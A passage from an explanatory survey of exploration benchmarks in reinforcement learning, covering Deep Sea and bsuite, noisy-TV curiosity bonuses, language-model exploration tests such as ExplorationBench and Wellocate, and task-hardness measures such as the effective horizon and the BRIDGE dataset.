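- The agent starts in the top-left corner of an N×N grid. At each step it drops one row and moves left or right, so an episode lasts N steps.
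- Each move to the right costs 0.01/N, and moves to the left are free.
- An agent that moves right at every step gets an extra reward of 1, for a return of 0.99.
- The agent has two actions, and which of them means "right" differs from square to square but stays fixed throughout training. As *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) explains, this stops an agent from succeeding merely because it tends to repeat one action.

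An agent that acts at random finds the reward with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode. An epsilon-greedy agent can do much worse, because it learns from the small penalties to move left. With ε at 0.05, an agent that prefers left everywhere moves right with probability 0.025 at each step, so at size 10 it succeeds about once in 10¹⁶ episodes.

Solving large grids requires *deep exploration*, which means the agent has to accept several small penalties in a row to reach a square where it can learn something. *ISL* (2019) explains that even the best explorer needs a number of episodes roughly proportional to N, because the grid has at most 2N² state-action pairs and each episode visits N of them.

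In bsuite, each agent gets 10,000 episodes at every even size from 10 to 50. It passes size N if its average regret per episode falls below 0.9 in fewer than 2ᴺ episodes. An agent that never finds the reward has a regret of about 0.99 per episode, so passing requires success in roughly one episode out of eleven. From size 14 upward, 2ᴺ is more than 10,000, so the agent has to pass within the 10,000-episode limit instead.

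The bsuite score is the share of sizes passed, so it leaves out much of the scaling curve. An agent that needs N episodes at size N and one that needs N² would both pass every size, although at size 50 the first needs 50 episodes and the second needs 2,500. An agent that needs N³ episodes would fail every size above 20 and score less than 0.3.

Osband and colleagues compared DQN, A2C (a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together) and Bootstrapped DQN. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which trains a group of value networks and follows one of them for a whole episode, scored well. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce. If the chosen network overrates a distant square, the agent heads there consistently instead of taking isolated random steps. Groups of fewer than 10 networks failed at large problem sizes, while 30 networks did little better than 10.

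Bootstrapped DQN's learning times grew so regularly up to size 50 that Osband and colleagues thought it might scale further. But *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* reports that a version with ten networks suddenly failed beyond about size 50. A scaling curve is therefore weak evidence about sizes outside the tested range. In the same experiments, a plain actor-critic algorithm similar to A2C got no further than about size 14 in 100,000 episodes, which is close to what exponential growth in learning time predicts.

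Later methods have gone well beyond bsuite's range:

- *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) reports that its agent, VAPOR-lite, solved sizes up to 100 within 40,000 episodes.
- *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024) presents HyperAgent, which solved sizes up to 120 with a limit of 10,000 episodes. The number of episodes it needed grew in proportion to N.
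- *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) reports that its agent settled on the best policy at size 20 after about 602 episodes, compared with 5,210 for Bootstrapped DQN with 20 networks.

At size 20, an agent acting at random would need about a million episodes, so both agents in the last comparison clearly explore deeply. It is now more useful to compare how fast they do so, but bsuite's pass-or-fail score mostly leaves speed out.

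### What bsuite requires of an experiment

Osband and colleagues list five qualities that an experiment should have:

- **Targeted:** performance depends on one key issue in reinforcement learning.
- **Simple:** the task leaves out confounding factors.
- **Challenging:** it pushes agents beyond their normal range.
- **Scalable:** it shows how performance changes with difficulty, instead of giving a result for one environment.
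- **Fast:** a run takes less than 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

Such experiments can help diagnose why a new exploration method doesn't raise an agent's score on a large game. The method may have failed, or something other than exploration may have limited the agent. Deep Sea can help distinguish these cases cheaply. In 2019, running DQN on the whole suite cost less than $6.

Osband and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks are small and don't need large neural networks. In Deep Sea, the agent observes exactly which square it is in. Success there doesn't guarantee success in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must also work out from the screen whether it has been somewhere before.

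Researchers can also tune methods to Deep Sea's structure. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), the original study of the task, adjusted its algorithms to learn faster when the environment has no randomness. It reports that this shortened learning times but did not change how they grew with N.

Tuning at each size is a more serious problem. For a version of Deep Sea with slipping, *Model-Free Active Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets the "prior scale", which controls how much the agent's networks disagree before they have data, to 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 for sizes 10 to 50. The resulting curve shows the performance of an agent retuned for every size. VAPOR-lite's result is more convincing here because it kept all but two of its Atari settings. A fair test would choose all settings on small grids and leave them unchanged on larger ones.

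### States, horizon and deception

Raising N in Deep Sea enlarges the grid, lengthens the episode, and requires the agent to make more correct moves in a row. If an agent fails at size 40, the experimenter can't tell which of these changes caused the failure.

To separate them, one could start with size 20 and change one property at a time:

| Version | States | Steps per episode | Random success |
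|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| A lamp shows one of ten colours, chosen at the start of each episode | 4,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| The reward arrives after a wait of 20 steps | 440 | 40 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Moving left at every step earns 0.5 | 400 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

The lamp does not affect random action, but an agent that learns about each state separately may need ten times as much experience. The wait makes it harder to work out which moves earned the reward. The reward for moving left is deceptive because it gives an agent that exploits it a reason to stop looking for something better.

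A longer episode doesn't always make a task harder. The robot on the five-by-five grid has exactly eight steps to reach the far corner, so one wrong move makes the attempt fail. If it had sixteen, it could often recover. Measures such as the effective horizon are therefore meant to estimate how far ahead an agent actually has to plan.

Some of bsuite's other experiments separate these properties. In the umbrella problem, only the first decision matters, and the agent learns much later whether it chose correctly. One experiment varies the delay from 1 to 100 steps, and another varies the number of irrelevant features from 1 to 100.

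### Noise and the noisy TV

Noise can change where an action leads. In the slipping version of Deep Sea, each move goes wrong with probability 0.05. If a single slip means missing the reward, even a perfect policy succeeds in only 60 per cent of episodes at size 10 and 8 per cent at size 50. Noise can also affect the reward. The stochastic Deep Sea in bsuite adds random variation to the reward with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the reward itself, so an agent can't recognise success from one visit.

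The "noisy TV" problem arises when noise attracts the agent instead of just slowing it down. No amount of data can reduce the uncertainty in television static. Hou and colleagues distinguish this *aleatoric uncertainty* from *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data can reduce.

How long the attraction lasts depends on the bonus. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) compares a bonus for surprise with the pseudo-count bonus. Suppose a display shows one of four equally likely symbols at random. The surprise bonus averages 2 bits per look forever. The pseudo-count bonus in this example is 1/√(n + 1) for a symbol seen n times, so it falls to about 0.1 after 400 looks, when each symbol has been seen about 100 times. But if every picture is new, counting each picture separately doesn't shrink the bonus.

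RND has the same weakness, because its fixed target does nothing about randomness in the observation itself. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows that when RND receives the noisy pixels, its bonus stays high because they keep forming new patterns. RND avoided this problem when it received the agent's position instead, but late in training the agent still spent only 52.8 per cent of its time in the half of the environment where there was something to learn.

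Another remedy is to pay for improvement in the agent's predictions. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on artificial curiosity in the early 1990s. Hou and colleagues' version, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), works in three steps:

1. A *dynamics model* predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. An *error model* estimates how large the error of the dynamics model's previous version would have been, on average, in the same situation.
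3. The bonus is the difference between the two errors on a logarithmic scale:

bonus = expected log error before the last update − log error now

If the agent learns how a door works and its squared error falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the bonus is ln 4, or about 1.39. The bonus fades once the agent can predict the door as well as possible. It also fades for static, because the error soon stops falling. When Hou and colleagues tested LPM on images of handwritten digits, the bonuses for predictable and random image changes both fell to zero after about 150 steps.

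The error model is needed because a single prediction may be good or bad by luck. Hou and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of the noise, that comparing individual errors can give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something. *Curiosity-Critic* reports a similar problem in experiments, where an early method that compared single errors could do worse than random action when there was noise.

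In a three-room maze with 2,176 states to visit, LPM reached 1,434 states when one wall showed static and 1,340 when an idle action filled the screen with a random picture, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise, LPM reached about 1,269 states, and EDT, which rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those earlier in the episode, reached 1,276.

A test in Mountain Car shows the trade-off more clearly. In the noisy version, one extra action freezes the car and replaces the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows coverage averaged over five runs.

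| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |

ICM collapsed because its features filter out only noise unrelated to the agent's actions, and here the agent's own action causes the noise. AMA, which is designed to estimate the unavoidable error and subtract it, did badly in both versions.

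LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added, but four methods did better without noise. With noise, LPM led ensemble disagreement, which rewards disagreement between several models, by 6 points. LPM's standard deviation across runs was 14.6, so five runs aren't enough to establish that lead. The test also only compares noise with no noise, so it shows that methods react differently but not how much noise each can tolerate. Measuring tolerance would require testing each method at several noise levels.

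### Language models with a limited number of queries

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, used adjustable tasks to test language models. A model gets a fixed number of queries, its *interaction budget*, and its score is the best value it finds divided by the best possible. Each task contains a trap that looks good early on:

- **HillSearch** hides a curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven lower ones. A query reveals the height at one point. A model that finds only the best of the lower peaks scores about 0.24. Making the tall peak narrower makes the task harder.
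- **TreeSearch** hides a value at each of 772 nodes in a tree. The model can only query nodes next to ones it has already seen. Three entrances lead to long branches that improve quickly and then level off, and three lead to shorter branches that start lower but keep rising. Increasing the share of trap entrances makes the task harder.
- **MaxSatSearch** asks for the right true-or-false settings of 15 variables. A query reveals how many of 120 conditions hold. Of these, 80 are copies of one condition on four variables, which a random guess satisfies once in 16 attempts. Involving more variables in the repeated condition makes it harder to satisfy by chance.

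The experimenters wrote a simple baseline for each task. In HillSearch, for example, it spends 80 per cent of the budget on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | HillSearch, 36 / 48 queries | TreeSearch, 36 / 60 queries | MaxSatSearch, 36 / 48 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.78 |
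| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 / 0.33 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.38 / 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.41 / 0.39 |
| Simple baseline | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.84 |

The baseline did better in all these settings. More reasoning made GPT-5 mini worse, and the small Qwen3-4B beat GPT-5 in TreeSearch. Larger budgets often helped only slightly. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.01 in TreeSearch when given two thirds more queries.

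The TreeSearch results are especially poor given how easy the traps are to detect. One step past the entrance, a good branch already has a higher value than a trap. In about 22 queries, a model could check all six entrances and one node beyond each, then follow a good branch to its end. Instead, the models tended to pick a branch and follow it to the bottom.

JafariRaviz and colleagues then split the budget among several independent runs and kept the best result. One long run could make all the same queries, so an ideal explorer would gain nothing from splitting the budget. The models often gained a lot. For example, if a model has a 20 per cent chance of success with the full budget and a 10 per cent chance with a quarter of it, the chance that at least one of four short runs succeeds is 34 per cent.

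How well splitting the query budget works depends on the length of each run. With 36 queries in TreeSearch, three runs of 12 raised GPT-5's score from 0.58 to 0.93, but four runs of 9 reached only 0.65. A good branch takes about 12 queries to finish, so nine aren't enough. Someone who doesn't know the depth of the tree wouldn't know how to split the budget.

Regular summaries of the search also helped Qwen2.5-7B, the only model that JafariRaviz and colleagues tested this way. With 48 queries, its HillSearch score rose from 0.33 to 0.62. But the harness's summaries listed the unexplored gaps between points, so the model didn't have to identify them itself.

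### Results from newer models

The GPT-5 results were obtained with reasoning set to a minimum and no way to run code, and they don't show how the strongest systems of late 2026 perform. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues tested ten newer systems in *ExplorationBench* (2026). In one of its worlds, AlienCode, a system has to discover the rules of a small programming language whose manual is wrong. For instance, a command to print 100 prints 127. The system can run up to 48 test programs over four rounds and must then solve 70 new tasks without running anything.

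Before exploring, no system solved more than 15.7 per cent of the tasks. In the best of three attempts, Claude Opus 5 reached 89.0 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.1. Systems given the same number of turns but no feedback solved at most 11 per cent. The strongest models can therefore learn a great deal from experiments they choose themselves.

Performance varied widely between attempts. Kimi K3 finished one at 79.0 per cent and another at 5.7 per cent. Progress usually came in jumps, and 6 of the 30 attempts ended at least 3 points below an earlier result. A smooth average over attempts would hide both the jumps and the declines.

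*ExplorationBench* also concludes that systems in AlienCode learn more when they design their own experiments. The median score was 67.4 per cent for systems that chose their experiments, compared with 41.2 when they received the same experiments and results. But the 67.4 is based on each system's best of three attempts, while the 41.2 is based on a single attempt. Using average scores instead of best scores, the median is 43.0, so most of the apparent advantage may come from picking the best attempt.

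Other recent results are also mixed. In one setting of *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026), Claude Opus 5 chose points over several turns and ended with an error of about 0.000001, compared with 0.026 for a standard statistical optimiser. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than random search. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) found that larger budgets helped all the models it tested, but with diminishing gains, and that weaker models levelled off sooner.

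A model's written plans can be a poor guide to how it explores. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their written reasoning, but a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with more novel choices. It was when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

### Exploring or measuring again

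When measurements are noisy, an agent also has to decide when to repeat one. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, study this choice with Wellocate, a simulated laboratory campaign. The agent searches 160,000 four-letter candidates with 60 measurements in 15 rounds of four. Only 7 per cent of candidates work, and the simulator rejects orders to measure the others. About 15 per cent of valid orders fail, and the rest return the true value with an error of about 7.3 per cent. At the end, the agent nominates one candidate.

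The grid version of the task uses generated values. Other versions use real measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ, with the letters scrambled so that models can't answer from memory. The best candidate in each version has a value of 8.762. The table compares five models with a scripted rule that tries small changes to its best candidate and repeats a fixed number of measurements each round.

| Agent | Grid: repeated measurements | Grid: value of final pick | GB1: repeated measurements | GB1: value of final pick |
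|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

The final picks on the grid are similar, but the models fell short for different reasons. Karim and Keon divide the shortfall into two parts:

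- *exploration loss* = best possible value − best value among the candidates measured
- *selection loss* = best value among the candidates measured − value of the final pick

Gemini 3.1 Pro's pick was about 1.07 below the best possible value. It lost 0.38 of this by choosing the wrong candidate among those it had measured, because it often relied on a single lucky reading. The scripted rule lost 0.23 in the same way. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 chose almost perfectly among their candidates but had measured too few. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign.

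Noise doesn't explain all this repetition. When Karim and Keon made every reading exact, the same three models still spent half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats. Giving the models a list of ten untried candidates sharply reduced the repetition. On GB1, the list also improved the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than 3 points, so these models seem to have repeated measurements partly because they could no longer generate good new candidates.

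Karim and Keon also ran the scripted rule at five noise levels. At the normal level, the rule did best with one repeat per round on the grid and with no repeats on the proteins, whose best candidates differ more in value and so are easier to tell apart. Repeats began to help at about four times the normal noise on PhoQ and only at about eight times on GB1. To judge a model's share of repeated measurements, a benchmark therefore has to compare it with the best share for that task and noise level.

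The scripted rule had some advantage because Karim and Keon chose its number of repeats after seeing which worked best. But a small policy they trained by reinforcement learning on other generated grids also picked better candidates than all five models on the grid. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the scripted rule on GB1, though the lead is uncertain. None of the models had tools or any memory beyond the record of earlier measurements, and a model that could run code might write a better search rule.

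## Measuring how hard a task is before using it as a test

When researchers make a task larger or noisier, they usually know which version is harder. They are much less sure which of two unrelated tasks is harder, or whether either needs any exploration. A *hardness measure* is a number they compute from the task itself to predict how hard it is to learn.

### Reaching states and estimating values

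Conserva and Rauber distinguish two kinds of difficulty. *Visitation complexity* is the difficulty of reaching all the states. *Estimation complexity* is the difficulty of working out the best policy from what the agent has seen. A long maze has high visitation complexity. A choice between two slot machines that pay out almost equally has high estimation complexity, because the agent needs many plays to tell which is better, even though it can try either one at any time.

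For example, an agent moves among four rooms in a row. At each step it moves left or right, staying where it is if it hits an end wall. It earns 1 point for every step it begins in room 4, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The *diameter* measures visitation complexity. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest, and count the steps it needs on average. The diameter is the largest of these numbers:

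D = max over pairs (s, s′) of [ min over policies π of E(steps from s to s′ under π) ]

In the example, the longest trip is from one end to the other, so the diameter is 3. If every move fails half the time and leaves the agent where it is, each move takes two attempts on average and the diameter is 6.

The *sub-optimality gap* of an action is what the agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

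Δ(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\* and Q\* are the state and action values under the best policy. When moves always succeed, room 4 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, room 3 is worth 9, room 2 is worth 8.1 and room 1 is worth 7.29. An agent that moves left from room 3 arrives in room 2, so the action is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 and its gap Δ is 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. The smaller the gap, the more evidence an agent needs to recognise the action as a mistake. Researchers add up 1/Δ over all the wrong actions to get one number for the whole task.

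The *environmental value norm* measures how much luck affects what happens next:

C = max over (s, a) of the standard deviation of V\*(s′)

Here s′ is the next state. C is 0 when moves always succeed. When they fail half the time, room 4 is still worth 10 but room 3 is worth only 8.18. An agent that moves right from room 3 is then equally likely to reach room 4 or stay in room 3, so the value of the next state has a standard deviation of 0.91.

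| Measure | Moves always succeed | Moves fail half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 3 | 6 |
| Gap for moving left in rooms 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.73, 1.54, 1.71, 0.90 | 0.55, 1.22, 1.49, 0.82 |
| Sum of 1/gap | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Value norm | 0 | 0.91 |

All of these measures leave out something important. The diameter ignores rewards and assumes the agent already knows the best route. The longest trip on the five-by-five robot grid takes eight steps, but a robot moving at random needs 936 episodes on average to complete it. The value norm is zero for every task without randomness in its moves, including a Deep Sea grid of any size.

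The sum over gaps can even make an easy task look hard. An action with a gap of 0.001 adds 1,000 to the sum, although an agent that never learns to avoid it loses almost nothing. The sum is therefore more relevant when the agent must find the best policy than when a nearly optimal one is enough. Conserva and Rauber also point out that almost all measures of this kind ignore noise in the rewards. If the reward in room 4 were very noisy, the agent would need many more visits to learn its average value, but the gaps would stay the same.

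One proposed standard for measures of task difficulty is completeness. A measure is *complete* if a nearly optimal agent always does worse on a task with a higher difficulty score than on one with a lower score. "Worse" can mean that the agent incurs more regret or needs more experience, and each criterion may require its own measure.

The closest attempt they describe is Wagenmaker and colleagues' *gap-visitation complexity*. In simplified form, it assigns each wrong action the value 1/(w × Δ²), where w is the probability of reaching the state and trying the action there during an episode. The measure assumes the exploration policy that minimizes the largest of these values. In their earlier example with two rooms, a deliberate detour to room 2 raises w for the actions there about a hundredfold. Nobody knows how to compute this measure efficiently, and it applies only to episodic tasks.

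### Colosseum's choice of tasks

Conserva and Rauber used the diameter and value norm to choose the tasks for a benchmark called Colosseum. It contains eight families of small, adjustable tasks, including grid worlds, a taxi problem and Deep Sea. The benchmark covers four settings, with or without episodes and with or without forced random actions. For each setting, they selected 20 tasks with widely differing diameters and value norms to include different combinations of the two kinds of difficulty.

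Neither the diameter nor the value norm tracks difficulty well alone. A test of both measures varied one property of a grid world at a time and compared each measure with the regret of an agent tuned for that task. If moves fail with probability p, each one takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, or ten when p is 0.9, so the diameter rises steeply. The agent's regret rose less steeply, because the choice of action also matters less when most moves fail. When the grid became larger, the diameter underestimated the increase in regret. The value norm fell as random or failed moves became more common, because neighbouring states became more alike in value.

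In the main comparison, each agent had 500,000 steps and 10 minutes of computing time per task, with 20 random seeds. The table shows normalised regret (lower is better), averaged over the 20 tasks in each setting. The version of Q-learning tested has a built-in incentive to explore.

| Setting | Q-learning | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, forced random actions | 0.81 | 0.30 | not tested |
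| Episodes, no forced actions | 0.83 | 0.35 | not tested |
| No episodes, forced random actions | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| No episodes, no forced actions | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

PSRL's poor results on tasks without episodes are weak evidence of how it explores, because it often ran out of computing time before completing a quarter of its steps and then had to keep using the best policy it had found.

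The results support choosing several tasks from each family. In the setting of the last row, UCRL2's regret on three versions of a simple grid ranged from 0.01 to 0.70, so a benchmark with only one of these grids could have made UCRL2 look excellent or poor. With forced random actions and no episodes, UCRL2 tended to have higher regret on tasks with a higher diameter and value norm, as assumed in the selection method. Q-learning and PSRL were affected more by the value norm.

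Conserva and Rauber also ran four neural-network agents, giving them a list of numbers that identified each state. DQN did best, and its regret depended more on the diameter than on the value norm. The opposite was true of the other three. Apparently, an agent that can't cope with noisy estimates will do badly even when states are easy to reach. But Colosseum's tasks are tiny compared with a video game, and its designers could describe each one completely.

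### BRIDGE and the success of random exploration

For real benchmark games, even the number of states is usually unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore wrote a program that starts from the opening state, tries every action in every state it reaches, and records the results. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains complete tables of these results for 155 tasks without randomness: 67 versions of Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a collection of games with computer-generated levels), and 33 MiniGrid worlds. The largest tasks have tens of millions of states.

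BRIDGE shortens episodes to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the tables manageable. In most of its Atari tasks, an action lasts half a second, so ten steps are five seconds of play. For Montezuma's Revenge, 10 steps were too few to earn any reward and 20 produced too many states, so BRIDGE uses 15 steps of 0.4 seconds each, or six seconds of play.

With complete tables, one can calculate how much experience different kinds of exploration should need. The *covering length* is the number of episodes after which an agent acting at random has at least an even chance of having tried every action in every state. For the robot on the five-by-five grid, this is roughly 5,000 episodes, compared with 649 for an even chance of reaching the reward. An agent often doesn't have to try every action in every state to find the best policy.

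The *effective horizon* takes this into account. Laidlaw and colleagues define it through a simple algorithm called GORP ("greedy over random policy"), which chooses one action at a time:

1. From the current state, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, then start again from the next state.

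With A actions and T steps per episode, GORP makes T decisions. Each decision requires Aᵏ × m episodes of T steps, so the total is T²Aᵏm steps. The effective horizon H is the smallest value of

H = k + log_A(m)

for which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The total can then be written as T²Aᴴ. In the worst case, an algorithm may have to try about half of all Aᵀ possible action sequences, so H replaces the full length of the episode in the exponent.

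If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, H is about as large as T. On the five-by-five grid, 70 sequences work. With k = 1, about 220 random continuations per action are enough, so H is at most about 4.9 instead of 8. H can also be small in a very long episode. Suppose there are two actions and the agent earns a point for every correct move until its first mistake. Random play earns about 2 points in total after a correct first move and nothing after a wrong one. A few attempts are enough to tell the two moves apart, whether the episode has 20 steps or 2,000, and even if the agent receives all its points at the end.

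Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the action values of a policy that always acts at random, then chose the highest-valued action in every state. Surprisingly, this gave an optimal policy in 104 of the 155 tasks, which led them to this measure. The next table compares this property with the results of PPO, a widely used algorithm that explores by sampling actions from its current policy. PPO counts as successful if it found an optimal policy within 5 million steps.

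| Best action under random play is optimal | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77 per cent of the tasks with the property and 29 per cent of those without it, but the property alone doesn't make exploration easy. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, every action that keeps the goal within reach has a positive value under random play, and all others have a value of zero. The best action under random play is then always optimal, so the task has the property even if random play would take a billion years to find the goal. The short version of Montezuma's Revenge also has the property.

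The agents' success is better evidence that exploration was easy. PPO, DQN or both found an optimal policy in 119 of the 155 tasks, although neither uses a strategy for seeking out new states. A more sophisticated exploration method can save some time on these tasks, but success on them isn't evidence that it solves problems random exploration doesn't. The result applies to short games without randomness, and longer episodes could well require more exploration.

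### How well the measures predict learning

Laidlaw and colleagues compared how much experience PPO and DQN needed with the amount each measure implies. Besides the measures above, they tested the *effective planning window*, which is how far ahead an agent must look if it ignores all later rewards, and a bound for R-MAX, a systematic explorer that assumes any untried action gives the highest possible reward. Each R-MAX episode either tries an action for the first time in some state or is already optimal, so with S states and A actions it needs at most S × A episodes.

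In the table, rank correlation shows how well a predictor orders the tasks an agent solved. The typical error is the median factor by which the predicted number of steps was off. The last column shows how often the predictor was right about whether PPO would succeed.

| Predictor | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Success predicted correctly, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
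| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Systematic explorer | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% |
| Result of the other agent | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

The worst-case bound is almost useless, since guessing that PPO always succeeds would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The effective horizon is clearly the best of the calculated measures. It ranks tasks well, but its error, a factor of 31, makes it a poor guide to how long an experiment should run. DQN's results predict PPO's about as well, and getting them doesn't require a table of every state.

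For choosing exploration tasks, the bound for the systematic explorer is more useful than its low correlation suggests. PPO and DQN don't explore systematically, so one wouldn't expect it to predict their results. But comparing it with the bound for GORP, which explores at random, indicates how much a task might reward better exploration. These figures follow from the numbers of states and effective horizons that Laidlaw and colleagues list:

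| Task | States | Effective horizon, at most | Steps for random exploration | Steps for systematic exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plunder (Procgen), one easy level | 20,600 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.1 million |
| Freeway, 50 steps | 34,000 | 8.1 | 18 million | 5.1 million |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 15 steps | 8,470 | 8.2 | 4 trillion | 2.3 million |
| MultiRoom with six rooms (MiniGrid) | 11,200 | 24.8 | 2 × 10²³ | 6.7 million |

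In Plunder, an agent that systematically searched every state would waste nearly all its time. In Freeway, random exploration and systematic search take fairly similar amounts of time. Montezuma's Revenge and MultiRoom suit an exploration benchmark because random exploration may be hopeless in them, while searching all the states is quite feasible. The effective horizon alone doesn't show this, since it is almost the same for Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge. The two games differ so much because Freeway has 3 actions and Montezuma's Revenge has 18. All these numbers are upper bounds, so only very large differences mean much.

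The effective horizon also doesn't account for a neural network's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. GORP, by contrast, learns what to do at each time step separately. In a 30-step version of Pong, the effective horizon implies about 5 billion steps and GORP took over 80 million, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to hit the ball once and then used the same skill in every round.

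Cutting a game short can also change how difficult it appears. For Freeway, the bound on the effective horizon is 9.1 when the game is cut to 70 steps, 55.4 at 100 steps and 30.3 at 200. Yet plain DQN scores about 30 out of a possible 34 in the full game. The mismatch may arise partly because the measure requires an exactly optimal policy, while a player who misses a few crossings still gets a good score.

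### The same task as numbers or as pixels

All of these measures assume the agent knows the state, but a network that receives an image must first work out the state from it. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) studied this difference with Pharos, a library that lets experimenters change what the agent observes without changing the task.

The experiments used two kinds of small grid world, with fewer than 100 states, and versions of Freeway and Breakout with up to millions of states. In each task, one agent saw a simple image and another received a list of numbers that fully described the state. The agents were otherwise the same, except for the part of the network that reads the input. DQN trained for 50,000 steps on the small tasks and 600,000 on the large ones. The table gives average returns for one task of each kind, all without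 added randomness. Frozen Lake is a grid with holes to avoid. In this version of Freeway, the agent can lose points.

| Task | DQN, image | DQN, numbers | PPO, image | PPO, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grid, 8×8 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Freeway, 20 cars, short lanes, slow player | −0.75 | −4.82 | −0.80 | −0.01 |
| Breakout, 12 rows by 10 columns, narrow paddle | 49.8 | 34.4 | 11.9 | 3.5 |

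DQN solved Frozen Lake almost perfectly when its observations were numbers and failed completely when they were images. In Freeway and Breakout, it usually did better with images. Conserva and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to what the numbers describe. In a small grid, they are just the agent's coordinates, but in the larger games they form a long list describing many objects, which neural networks may handle less well than images.

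The measures from the earlier sections depend only on states, actions and rewards, so they can't account for how the agent observes the task. The diameter of Frozen Lake, for example, is the same whether the agent sees it as an image or as coordinates. Conserva and colleagues tried to predict DQN's regret with a linear formula that combined the diameter, gaps and effective horizon with the kind of task and observation, but it explained only 9 per cent of the variation. Separate formulas explained about 60 per cent for numeric observations and 30 per cent for images.

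Formulas for each kind of task did better still, explaining 96 per cent of the variation in Frozen Lake, 92 in Breakout, 67 in Freeway and 42 in the simple grids. The Frozen Lake figure is less impressive than it looks, because the formula had five adjustable numbers and there were only six versions of the task, each with two kinds of observation. The useful predictors also differed between kinds of task. In Freeway, only the form of the observation was statistically significant.

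Conserva and colleagues conclude that *representation hardness*, the difficulty that comes from the form of the observation, often matters more than the difficulty of the underlying task. They say their findings don't depend on the choice of agent, since PPO's performance had a correlation of 0.81 with DQN's. But in all ten versions of Freeway without added randomness, DQN did better with images than with numbers, while PPO did better with numbers in nine, although PPO's results varied widely between runs. The correlation across very different tasks can easily be high despite such a reversal. So representation hardness depends on the learner as well as on the observation, and a single number for each task may not capture it.

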